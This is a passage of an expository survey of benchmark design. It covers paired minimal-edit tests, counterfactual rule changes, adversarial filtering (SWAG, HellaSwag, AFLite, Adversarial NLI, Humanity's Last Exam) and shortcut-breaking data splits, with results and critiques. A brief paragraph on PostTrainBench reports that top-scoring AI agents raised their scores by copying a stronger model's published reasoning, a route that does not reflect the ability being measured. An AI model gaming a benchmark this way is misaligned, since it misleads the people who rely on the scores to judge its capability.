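Newer results come from CORE-100, the benchmark in *The Model Says Walk*. It has 100 scenarios about everyday choices, each in two versions. An unstated constraint rules out the tempting option in one version, and a small edit removes that constraint in the other. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the better choice because a couch is too heavy to carry. Ten models answered each version seven times in July 2026. The table shows five of them, with the percentage of right answers in each version and the number of scenarios in which a model's most common answer was right in both versions.

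| Model | Constraint present | Constraint absent | Both right, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3 | 88.3 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 81.6 | 81 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4 | 76.3 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6 | 69.4 | 63 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4 | 60.6 | 41 |

All ten models did worse when the constraint was absent. Claude Opus 4.6 would have come first if the benchmark had included only questions with the constraint, but it came fourth on the paired score. The human raters chose the expected action 96.5% of the time with the constraint and 90.2% without it. These figures are a generous estimate of human performance, because the same ratings were used to choose the scenarios. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro separated the two versions better than the raters did.

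The errors look like a fixed preference rather than random slips. When a model failed a pair, it almost always gave the same answer to both versions. If Llama 4 Scout's errors had been independent, it would have got both versions wrong in about eight scenarios. It got both wrong in one, and the other nine models never did.

The benchmark's most basic kind of constraint is that an object has to be at the destination, such as a car at a car wash. The ten models answered these questions correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92–100% for the other kinds. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to get new tyres put on a car, they chose to drive only 46% of the time. Several of these models now have successors, so the exact scores are somewhat dated.

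Paired scoring also changes which fixes seem to work. On the researchers' earlier benchmark of 500 questions, which were not closely matched pairs, telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering raised its score by 9 points. On CORE-100, the same instruction made almost no difference when the constraint was present, and GPT-5.4 applied absent constraints about 5 points more often.

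Another version of the method changes the misleading cue gradually. For seven models with public weights, the researchers varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly each model preferred walking. Distance should make no difference, because the car has to be at the car wash. In every model, however, the preference for walking weakened with distance, much as it did when the errand was fetching a coffee. Needing the car only shifted the whole curve towards driving. GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer at 100 metres, but apparently because it had little preference for walking to begin with.

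### Same question, new numbers

A designer can also change an item's details while keeping every step of the solution the same. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates with slots for names and numbers, adding conditions on the numbers so that, for instance, divisions come out whole. Filling each template 50 times gave 50 test sets of 100 questions each. A model that had learned to solve the problems should do equally well on all of them, while one that had memorised the original answers would do badly.

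The researchers tested 25 models. The gap between a model's best and worst set was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and around 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Sampling noise can explain this variation, which the researchers took as a sign that the models' reasoning was fragile. If a model gets 80% of questions right, its score on a set of 100 has a standard error of up to 4 points. With a standard error of 4 points, the best and worst of 50 sets would typically be about 18 points apart. A somewhat smaller gap is to be expected, because every set uses the same templates and some of them are easy for a given model whatever the numbers are.

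The same problem affects another of their findings. As they added clauses to the questions, accuracy fell and scores varied more between sets. They suggest that the models had more trouble matching the questions to familiar patterns. But the standard error on 100 questions is 3 points at 90% accuracy, 4 at 80% and 4.9 at 60%, so sampling error alone would make scores vary more as accuracy fell.

The drop in average scores is better evidence. For 21 of the 25 models, accuracy on the original questions was above the middle of the range for the new sets. The originals may have leaked into training data, or their numbers may have been a little easier, although Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the new numbers close to the original ones and checked that the models could handle the arithmetic. The 25 results aren't independent, since all the models answered the same 100 original questions. The drop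 was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B.

A third experiment, which added a remark that sounds relevant but shouldn't change the answer, had much larger effects. In one problem, someone picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis picked on Sunday are smaller than average. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted those five. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65% on such questions, and o1-preview, then one of the strongest models, also did substantially worse. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the remark mostly didn't help. Part of the effect may come from a convention of school mathematics, where a number in the question is usually there to be used.

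### Changing the rule

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes a task as a function of an input and a "world", the conditions under which the answer is worked out. Its tests keep the items and change the world, which ordinary tests leave at its default while they vary the input. In base 9, for example, 27 + 16 is 44, because 7 + 6 makes one nine and four left over. The method of adding and carrying is the same as in base 10, so a model that has learned the general method should do about as well in both.

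A model might fail only because it misunderstood the new rule. To catch this, the researchers wrote comprehension checks, which are much easier questions whose answers still depend on the changed rule. For base 9, they asked for the number after a given one, such as 30 after 28. The table shows some results for GPT-4, in per cent, when it was told to think step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule score | Comprehension check |
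|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | Two cards must share a number, the third must differ | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
| Drawing logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

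GPT-4 did worse on the changed version of all 11 tasks in the study, though by very different amounts. The chess score is close to the 50% that guessing would give. The comprehension checks make misunderstanding an unlikely explanation for most of GPT-4's failures, but they are less help with weaker models. Anthropic's Claude of early 2023 got 0.9% of the base-9 sums right but also failed more than half of the checks, so it may not have known what base 9 was.

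Changing a rule tests whether a model follows the new rule only if the change alters the answer. The sum 12 + 13 is 25 in both base 9 and base 10, so a model that ignores the change of base still gets it right. Wu and colleagues had the same problem when they asked models to write programs for a version of Python that indexes from 1. GPT-4's score on all 164 problems fell from 87.4% to 68.2%, but an ordinary Python solution would still pass on most of them. On the 53 problems where it would fail, the score fell from 82.5% to 40.5%.

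A more recent version of this test uses competition mathematics. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models trained by reinforcement learning and learned little from ordinary test scores. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 74.0% on the MATH benchmark whether it was trained on the benchmark's training set or directly on its test set. The researchers therefore used Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the main rule behind each problem, replace it with an invented one, and write a new solution. In one problem, the number of divisors of 12 is found by adding 3 and 2 instead of multiplying them, so the answer becomes 5 instead of 6.

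The 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on a balanced set of ordinary problems and 41.2% on the altered ones. A 3-billion-parameter model fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 93% to be unambiguous and 95% to be solvable. Even if the models failed every faulty problem, that would explain at most about 12 points of the 34-point and 28-point drops.

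The study also has no comprehension check, and its altered problems come from only a subset of the ordinary ones, so the two scores may not cover equally hard material. In one published example, subtraction comes before multiplication, and the reader must apply this rule to "3x − 2", but many people would read "3x" as a single quantity whatever the rule says. Another example defines speed as time divided by distance but gives the answer in kilometres per hour. The researchers tested only models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the results don't show whether that training caused the problem.

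GPT-4 and Qwen2.5 are now old models, so their scores are weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 would handle a changed rule. The method has spread. Some designers invent physical laws for simulated worlds, and others keep the task the same but change the file formats or tool outputs around it.

### Flaws in the edits

An edit can easily change more than intended. *The Model Says Walk* reports that of 100 pairs checked from the team's earlier benchmark, only 4 were close enough to count as minimal edits. The two versions differed in length by about 10 words on average. For CORE-100, the team allowed a difference of at most two words and required two auditors to agree that only the intended fact had changed. At least four of five raters also had to agree on the better action in each version. Of 141 candidate scenarios, 41 were rejected, including one that assumed a jewellery shop wouldn't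 replace a watch battery, though many do.

Sometimes an edit changes the cue as well as the answer. One of the edited film reviews in Gardner and colleagues' set replaces a "promising" premise with a "perfect" one and "copious" gags with "hilarious" ones. A system that only counts positive words would get both versions right, so BERT's consistency of 78% on film reviews is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. To test for more than word counting, an editor would have to reverse the verdict while keeping the praise, perhaps by attributing it to a critic the reviewer disagrees with.

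Editors can also introduce new cues. If they mostly turn true statements into false ones, a model can use any trace of editing to guess "false". It helps to start with both true and false statements and edit in both directions. The designer can then rerun the word counts and partial-input baselines from the previous section on the finished set, and train a classifier to tell edited items from originals. When an edit adds a clause, a control item should add an irrelevant clause of the same length. CORE-100 does this for versions that state the constraint outright, and the irrelevant clauses made almost no difference to the models' answers.

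Some edits just make the item harder. Gardner and colleagues warn against this, but their own edits to DROP added reasoning steps. For four other datasets, team members answered at least 100 original items and their edited versions. The table gives the drop in points from the original to the edited items.

| Dataset | Drop for people | Drop for the model |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 1.2 | 4.6 |
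| ROPES | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| Quoref (working out who a passage refers to) | 6.8 | 15.1 |

On film reviews, difficulty explains almost none of the model's drop. On Quoref it might explain nearly half, but the human figures come from so few items that they could easily be off by several points. Reporting the human drop alongside the model's is more informative than reporting the model's alone.

Grading can be wrong even when the items are edited well. In a test of automatic grading for CORE-100, GPT-5.4 graded answers using notes that described the constraint. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers to questions without the constraint as wrong, because it still enforced the constraint. When given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no errors in 480 cases. Each version of an item needs its own marking instructions.

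### When the edits become training data

Once a designer publishes the edits, developers can train on them, deliberately or not. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new items from HANS's templates to MultiNLI's training set, making it about 8% larger, and most of the models then did very well on HANS.

To see what the models had learned, the researchers left some templates out of the extra training data and tested on those. BERT coped well with some sentence types it hadn't trained on, such as ones beginning with "certainly" or "probably", but it scored 0% on passive sentences where the right answer was "entailment". The extra training data had included many passive sentences, none with that answer, so BERT had probably replaced its old shortcut with a new one, that a passive premise means "no entailment". The extra training also improved BERT's results on a separately built set of comparisons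 between two things, especially short ones.

Training on edited examples can be a reasonable way to improve a model. Gardner and colleagues, for instance, cite work that used them to reduce gender and racial bias. But after such training, similar edits are no longer a good test, even if the items are new, because a model can learn the templates behind them. The designer has to hold back whole types of edit. CORE-100 has a milder form of the problem, since the car-wash question went viral in February 2026, months before the models were tested. A model that has only learned to answer "drive" still fails the paired version, but one trained on both versions might not.

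### What does a drop on a changed rule prove?

Suppose a model adds almost perfectly in base 10 but badly in base 9. It may have learned only a procedure tied to base 10. Or it may have learned the general method but apply it less reliably in an unfamiliar setting, as a person might drive less reliably on the other side of the road.

The best evidence for the narrow procedure is that a variant's familiarity matters more than its similarity to the original task. GPT-4 scored 74.0% in base 16 and 60.2% in base 8, both common in computing, but 56.5% in base 11 and 38.6% in base 9, which are closer to base 10 but rarely used. Base 16 needs six extra digits, so if difficulty alone explained the scores, it should have been among the worst. Similarly, among altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best at finding chords in the one that guitarists often use.

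However, 16 worked additions in the prompt raised GPT-4's base-9 score from 38.6% to 88.4%, and its base-8 score reached 99.9%. Sixteen examples can't contain all the base-9 sums in the test, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. The 38.6% score seems to measure how readily GPT-4 used the method without help, more than whether it had the method. Wu and colleagues instead emphasise the gap that remained after the examples.

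Another of their arguments is less convincing. When the numbers went from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They see the slower decline in base 10 as a sign of memorisation. But a constant chance of an error at each digit would reduce 38.6% to about 15% (0.386 squared). There are also 81 million possible sums of two four-digit numbers, too many for a model to have memorised more than a small share. The scores in bases 11 and 16 fell further than a constant error rate would predict, so that doesn't fully explain the results either.

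Wu and colleagues think a model may be doing some of both. Across most of their tasks, the models that did better under the usual rule also did better under the changed one, which suggests that some of the skill carries over. They also point out that the changed tasks may be harder in ways that are difficult to measure. For example, someone asked for the fifth note of a tune in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then shift it, which takes an extra step. Such added difficulty could make the measured drops in performance too large, but the drops could also be too small, because the models may have seen some of the changed versions in training.

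The wrong answers would help separate the explanations. If a model says that 27 + 16 is 43 in base 9, it has used base 10. If it says 45, it has probably tried to use base 9 and slipped. Chen and colleagues describe three failures in detail, and in all three the model gave the answer that the ordinary rule produces. A count over every error would be much stronger evidence than three examples, and it would take almost no extra work, since the designer already knows the ordinary answer to each item.

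## Adversarial filtering: keeping the items a model gets wrong

In adversarial filtering, the designer picks a model, often called the adversary, and selects or writes items that it gets wrong, expecting any shortcuts the model has learned to fail on them. Unlike writing a contrast set, this doesn't require someone to decide what to change in each item. However, it finds only items that the chosen model gets wrong, while an audit looks for cues that many systems could use.

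### Replacing wrong answers that are too easy

The term "adversarial filtering" comes from *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), a test of common sense with 113,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question gives one caption from a video, the start of the next caption and four possible endings, and the task is to pick the most likely ending. In one question, a woman on stage sits down at a piano, and the right answer is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys.

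The right ending is the real next caption. If people had written the wrong endings, they might have left the same kinds of clues as the crowd workers who wrote SNLI. The researchers instead had a small language model write 1,023 candidates for each question, and chose among them like this:

1. Give each question nine of its machine-written endings.
2. Split the questions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
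3. Train a classifier on the larger part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
4. In the smaller part, find machine-written endings that the classifier rates below the real one. Replace two of them per question with candidates that it finds more convincing.
5. Repeat from step 2 with a new split until the classifier stops getting worse.

Because the split changes each time, a model trained on any part of the finished dataset should do badly on the rest, even though both parts come from the same distribution. This should hold at least for models like the classifier.

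The classifier used only features of style, such as length, word choice and how predictable the text was. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then removed endings that were gibberish or more convincing than the real one. People answered 88% of the final questions correctly, and the best model answered 59% correctly.

### How SWAG fell to BERT

BERT came out a few months later and scored over 86% on SWAG, where guessing would score 25%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) worked out how it did this by training and testing it on versions of SWAG with information removed.

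| What BERT saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Context and endings | 86.7% |
| Endings only | 74.8% |
| Endings only, with the words of each shuffled | 60.4% |

Even with no context and the words in random order, BERT beat the best earlier model, which was given the full text in its original order. BERT had mostly learned to recognise machine-written text.

The filter could not have prevented this, because all 1,023 candidates came from the same weak language model. In a rerun of the filtering with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy on those endings never dropped below about 75%. With endings written by GPT, a stronger language model, its accuracy dropped below 30%.

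HellaSwag, the successor, therefore used GPT to write the endings and BERT-Large to filter them. It also replaced SWAG's film captions with longer passages from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles. After filtering, BERT scored about 35% on one-sentence endings, 40% on two and 50% on three, since longer endings gave it more chances to detect errors in the machine-written text. HellaSwag used two-sentence endings as a compromise, and people scored 93.5% on them. On the remaining video captions, BERT scored at chance, but people scored only 60% until crowd workers removed false endings that sounded right over several rounds of review.

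On the finished set of 70,000 questions, people scored 95.6% and BERT-Large 47.3%. BERT-Large was the best of the models tested, even though it had been used to filter the questions. A copy trained on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, which supports the view that it had learned SWAG's quirks.

HellaSwag still had some of SWAG's fault. As the section on audits describes, Chandak and colleagues later trained a classifier on HellaSwag's endings alone, and it scored 87%.

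### AFLite: removing the most predictable items

AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", deletes items from an existing dataset, so it doesn't need a machine that can write plausible replacement answers. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) developed it for *WinoGrande*, a large collection modelled on the Winograd Schema Challenge. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy. If "large" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. Crowd workers wrote questions in such pairs, called twins, and 53,000 questions passed a check by other workers.

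The filtering then went as follows:

1. Fine-tune a language model, here RoBERTa, on 6,000 of the questions, and discard those questions.
2. Use it to convert each remaining question into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
3. Train a simple linear classifier on the embeddings of 10,000 random questions, and have it answer the others. Do this 64 times with different random samples.
4. Give each question a predictability score, which is the share of right answers from classifiers that had not trained on it.
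5. Delete the 500 questions with the highest scores, counting only scores of at least 0.75.
6. Repeat from step 3 until fewer than 500 questions reach 0.75.

In the first round, each question is left out of the training sample about 50 times out of 64. If the classifiers answer it correctly in 45 of those 50, its score is 0.9 and it is likely to be removed. About a quarter of the questions, 12,282 in all, remained after filtering. The best model scored 79.1% on the new benchmark, and people scored 94.0%.

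AFLite can find patterns that counting words would miss. In one deleted pair of sentences, a monkey loved playing with the balls but ignored the blocks because he found them "exciting" in one version and "dull" in the other. A model can solve both by matching the positive word to the thing the monkey loved. No single word reveals the answer, but the pattern recurs across the dataset. This pattern may not be a shortcut, because knowing that animals play with things they find exciting seems like common sense. The algorithm cannot distinguish a cue that the designer wants to forbid from an easy use of the intended rule.

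Filtering also undid part of the counterfactual design, because AFLite can delete one twin and keep the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the surviving questions had lost their twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) says slightly more than half had. By then a system called UNICORN had scored 91.2%, but the 2022 paper did not consider this much progress in common sense. GPT-4 later scored 87.5% when given a few examples, according to *WinoWhat* (2025).

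Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested AFLite more widely. These are their results on SNLI, in per cent:

| | Full SNLI | Filtered SNLI | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 62.6 | 30.0 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 48.5 | 23.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 77.8 | 10.3 |

The filtered version also has a much smaller training set, but that explains little of the drop, since RoBERTa scored 88.3% after training on a random subset of the same size. The hypothesis-only model's large drop shows that AFLite removed many of the cues that the partial-input baselines had found, although its score of 48.5% is still well above the 33% for guessing.

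The best evidence that the filtering removed shortcuts comes from HANS, a challenge set built around word overlap. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the third of SNLI kept by a less strict filter, then tested it on the HANS items where each shortcut fails. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence entails any unbroken run of its own words. On the items where that assumption fails, the model's accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 28.2% after training on all of SNLI and 19.6% after training on a random third. Results on most other tests changed little. Reif and Schwartz (2023) argue in *Fighting Bias with Bias* that subtle biases survive such filtering and become harder to study.

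### Writing questions against a live model

People can also write new items while the adversary answers them. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built *Adversarial NLI* this way. A crowd worker saw a short passage and a target label, such as "entailment", and wrote a hypothesis to fit both. The worker immediately saw the model's answer and its probability for each label. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If the model was wrong, the worker explained why the hypothesis deserved its label, and two other people checked the label. A third person decided when those two disagreed.

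In one example, a news story describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field and left as the crowd chanted its name. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. That follows from the story, but the model answered "neutral".

After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the collected items and used it as the adversary in the next round. The adversary was BERT in round 1 and groups of RoBERTa models in rounds 2 and 3. Verified errors fell from 18% of the items written in round 1 to about 8% in round 2 and 9% in round 3, and workers took longer to find each one. Only verified errors went into the test sets. Some came from workers whose items never appeared in the training data, so a model couldn't get those right by learning the writers' habits.

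*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this procedure into an open web platform, starting with language inference, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. People fooled the models in 33% to 44% of the collected examples, depending on the task. For hate speech, they also made small edits to about half of the later entries to change their labels, which gave the dataset some of the strengths of a contrast set.

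### A worked example: two equally good models

Suppose that models A and B each answer 80% of 1,000 items correctly, and their errors are independent. If the designer keeps only the 200 items that A gets wrong, A scores 0% on the filtered set and B still scores 80%. The two models are equally accurate on the full set, so the gap exists only because A was used as the filter.

Two more models make the problem worse. C is weaker than A, but its errors are also independent. D is a version of A that fixes half of A's mistakes and makes no new ones.

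| Model | All 1,000 items | The 200 items that A gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% |
| B | 80% | 80% |
| C | 70% | 70% |
| D | 90% | 50% |

D is the best model, but it comes third on the filtered test. C fails 240 items that A gets right, and the filter removed all of them.

Real models share many errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but Adversarial NLI shows it clearly. The BERT and RoBERTa models in the table below were trained on the same data, SNLI and MultiNLI. The figures are percentages, and guessing would score 33.

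| Test set | Adversary | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | None | 86.7 | 90.8 |
| Round 1 | BERT | 0.0 | 47.6 |
| Round 2 | RoBERTa models | 28.9 | 25.4 |
| Round 3 | RoBERTa models | 28.8 | 22.1 |

BERT scores zero in round 1 because it was the adversary. In rounds 2 and 3 it beats RoBERTa, the stronger model on ordinary tests, although both score below chance. Sampling noise might explain the gap in round 2, but the gap in round 3 is too large for that.

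Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, ran a larger test with AFLite. They filtered the evaluation items of four datasets with each of 18 models, then ranked all 18 on the remaining items. Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. With the strongest filter, no model scored above 45% on MultiNLI, where most had scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. But the ranking changed a good deal depending on which model did the filtering.

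Some of that instability is probably noise, as Phang and colleagues point out. When all the models score between 35% and 45% on a three-way task, a few lucky answers can move one up several places. But noise doesn't explain their finding that a system usually fell several places in the ranking, and never rose, when the filter came from the same pretrained model. A model used as the filter can still keep its lead, as happened on HellaSwag.

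Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a varied group of models, which would spread the disadvantage more evenly. They also advise against using the adversary's score to describe how hard the test is.

### A worked example: wrong answer keys

Filtering against several models doesn't remove faulty items. Suppose 30 of 1,000 items have a wrong answer key. A baseline gets 90% of the 970 sound items right. It also gives sensible answers to the other 30, but these are all marked wrong because they don't match the key.

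The baseline gets 873 sound items right, and the filter deletes them. That leaves 97 sound items and the 30 faulty ones, 127 in all. The share of items with a wrong answer key rises from 3% to 24%, so a system that answered every question correctly would score only 76%.

A better baseline increases the share of faulty items. If it got 97% of the sound items right, about 29 of them would remain alongside the 30 faulty ones, and about half the filtered benchmark would be faulty.

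Ambiguous items survive in much the same way. SNLI and MultiNLI include five annotators' labels for each evaluation item, so Phang and colleagues could measure agreement on the items that AFLite kept. Agreement was lower than in the full datasets, and it fell further as the filtering model got stronger. It was very high on the items that AFLite deleted in its first pass. We can't tell from these data whether the surviving items are mislabelled, ambiguous or just difficult, and the ten-point drop in human performance on filtered SNLI could reflect any of these.

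A designer who filters should therefore have people check the remaining items more carefully than they would an ordinary dataset. The checkers should answer each question before seeing the answer key. Where informed people still disagree, Phang and colleagues suggest testing whether a model can predict the spread of human answers, since a single majority label hides the disagreement.

### Are the results usable as benchmarks?

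*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) argues that collecting items that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. It rewards developers for building models that differ from the adversary without being better, like C in the example above. A developer could do this by avoiding all the data the adversary trained on. Filtering can also remove every item that tests a skill the adversary already has, so a later model could lose that skill without losing any points.

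In a talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman makes the stronger claim that such test sets can measure neither the relative nor the absolute performance of models. His argument about relative performance is the one above, with Phang and colleagues' results as evidence. On absolute performance, he points out that a person who makes occasional mistakes would score 0% on a test made only of those mistakes, and nobody would conclude that the person can't read. He worries that researchers who quote such scores will understate what AI systems can do and leave the public unprepared for their effects.

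Kiela and colleagues make the case for collecting data against live models, over and over. Fixed benchmarks were wearing out within a year or so, while models that had passed them still failed simple examples. They also think that a model's worst performance matters more than its average in critical uses. They accept many of the objections and offer partial remedies:

- Writers may focus on one model's quirks, so designers should put several different kinds of model in the loop.
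- A new model may forget what an old one knew, so it should also take the tests from all the earlier rounds, along with good fixed test sets.
- The items may be unnatural, so designers should combine them with ordinary data.
- Each item in Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI, but the benchmark may last longer.

Benchmark designers who use adversarial filtering concede that a test can't anticipate future models. They can only hope that a group of good current models is a reasonable stand-in.

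Bowman seems right about scores on the collected items, at least for ranking models. But his argument doesn't apply to how often people manage to fool the model, which the procedure also measures. That rate counts failed attempts as well as successful ones, so it isn't automatically zero for the adversary. Bowman and Dahl themselves say that contests comparing how hard it is to find valid errors in different systems could be useful. The rate still depends on the writers' skill, their pay and how many tries they get, so a fair contest would have to keep those the same for every model.

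Bowman recommends building the benchmark itself slowly, by choosing what to test, hiring careful people to collect representative examples and checking those examples thoroughly. The benchmark can be small because models no longer need a large training set for each task. Adversarial examples can help the designer decide which abilities to include. Bowman also mentions using people who lack the relevant expertise as the adversary, which would make the items hard without targeting any particular model.

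### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known recent benchmark that screens questions against models. Nearly 1,000 people, most of them academics or holders of graduate degrees, contributed its 2,500 public questions, which cover more than a hundred subjects. One question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

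Each question first went to several leading models. It advanced only if they failed it or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped improve the questions, and the organisers and other experts chose the final set. Contributors received $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

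At launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and OpenAI's o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues say the low scores are partly by design. They attribute the few correct answers partly to chance, because a model that fails a question once may get it right on another try, and they warn against reading much into small changes near zero. The scores do show that the models' errors were far from independent. OpenAI's o3-mini, released after the organisers had collected the questions, scored only 13.4% on those without images. If its errors had been unrelated to those of the screening models, it would have done about as well on these questions as on the rejected ones.

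The top score had reached about 38% by February 2026, when *Watson & Holmes* appeared. That is a large improvement, but the launch scores are a poor baseline because the screen had pushed them down.

Wrong answer keys were a particular risk, for the reason in the second worked example. If every attempt with a wrong key passed the screen, the share of wrong keys would have grown by a factor of up to 5.4 (70,000 divided by 13,000), for example from 3% to 16%, before the experts saw the questions. The prizes also gave contributors a reason to submit anything that models got "wrong". In July 2025, the research lab FutureHouse checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions against published papers and estimated that about 29% had answers that conflicted with the literature. We don't know the error rate among all submitted questions, so we can't say how much of this came from the screening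 and how much from the difficulty of writing expert questions.

### Hard at launch, or hard to game

shash42 argues that designers shouldn't aim for a low score at launch, though they like one because it shows room for progress and attracts attention. If a benchmark is built from one model's failures, that model scores 0% at launch, but a new model can score far higher without being any better, like model B in the first worked example. shash42 acknowledges that real models' errors aren't independent, but even a partial effect would make scores rise faster than ability, and people would learn to ignore such rises.

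His alternative is to design benchmarks on which scores stay low even when someone tries to raise them. Before release, the designer imagines a model trained on many similar items until it scores 90%, and asks what that model still couldn't do. The designer then tries some of the easier ways to raise the score, such as better prompts, a better harness or training a small model, because a benchmark wasn't hard to begin with if a few lines of prompting are enough.

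One of his examples is PostTrainBench, which gives an AI agent ten hours and a single GPU to improve a small language model. People read the results as a sign of how well AI can automate AI research. The agents with the best scores mostly looked for published reasoning by a stronger model and trained the small one to imitate it. That works well on this benchmark, but a laboratory building the world's strongest model has no stronger one to copy. Someone who asked how to raise the score would find this problem fairly quickly, but someone who only checked that the starting score was low would miss it.

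Whether a benchmark meets this standard also depends on the models available at the time. HellaSwag met it in 2019, when even a BERT-Large trained on its questions did badly. It no longer did once a classifier built on a newer language model could exploit the endings alone. A benchmark that stays in use needs rechecking whenever much stronger models appear.

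## Splitting data so that the shortcut fails at test time

A designer who controls both the training and test data can divide the items between them, without editing them, so that a cue that predicts the answer in training no longer does so in the test. This needs little or no new writing or labelling, but the designer has to know or suspect a cue, or at least know where one might come from.

### Reversing a correlation

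In visual question answering, a system gets a photograph and a question about it. Early systems often ignored the photograph. They answered "2" to questions beginning "how many" and "white" to questions about colour, and they scored well because those answers were common in the test too. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, rearranged a standard dataset, VQA v2, into a new split called VQA-CP, for "changing priors":

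1. Pool the items and group them by the first few words of the question together with the answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" share a group if both answers are "white", but not if one is "black".
2. Put each whole group into either training or the test, until the test has about a third of the data.
3. Along the way, pick training groups that cover the words and answers in the test, so that few test items depend on something the system has never met.

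Five systems then did much worse. The figures are percentages.

| System | VQA v2, all questions | VQA-CP, all questions | VQA-CP, yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question's first words | 32.1 | 8.8 | 19.4 |
| Network that sees only the question | 43.0 | 16.0 | 35.1 |
| Neural Module Networks | 51.6 | 27.5 | 38.9 |
| Stacked Attention Networks | 52.0 | 25.0 | 38.4 |
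| Winner of the 2016 VQA challenge | 59.7 | 36.3 | 41.0 |

All five systems scored below chance on yes-or-no questions, so they were relying on a cue that now predicted the wrong answer. The third- and fourth-ranked systems also swapped places.

### A shift that everyone can predict

VQA-CP became the standard test of whether such systems resist language cues, and scores on it rose steadily. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) found that much of the improvement came from exploiting how the data was split. If all the "yes" items for questions with the same opening words went into training, only "no" items could be left for the test. A system can therefore do well by giving whichever answer was rare in training, without looking at the photograph.

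They showed this with a deliberately useless program. It counts how often each answer follows each of 65 question openings in training, then picks an answer at random with probability inversely proportional to its count. If 90% of the training answers to "is there a" are "yes" and 10% are "no", the weights are 1/0.9 and 1/0.1, so the program outputs "no" 90% of the time.

| Method | Held-back training items | Test: yes/no | Test: numbers | Test: other | Test: all |
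|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted guessing | 24.4 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 31.8 |
| Ordinary trained model | 64.7 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 38.8 |
| Same model, its top answer struck out | 30.9 | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 | 40.6 |
| Same model, with a penalty | 54.2 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 55.4 |
| Best published method overall | – | 72.6 | 31.1 | 47.0 | 52.0 |

Inverted guessing beat every published method in the comparison on yes-or-no and number questions. The penalty in the fourth row, which resembles several of those methods, pairs each training question with a random photograph and penalizes the model for still giving the right answer. With the penalty's strength tuned on the test set, the model beat the best published score. But it gained only about a quarter of a point on the "other" questions, which are the hardest to guess, and it lost ten points on ordinary items held back from training.

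VQA-CP came without an official validation set, the separate set on which developers normally choose their settings, so developers commonly tuned on the test set. Any setting that pushes a model away from the usual answers raises the test score, and a developer who tries enough settings will find one. A method could therefore exploit the reversal without anyone intending it.

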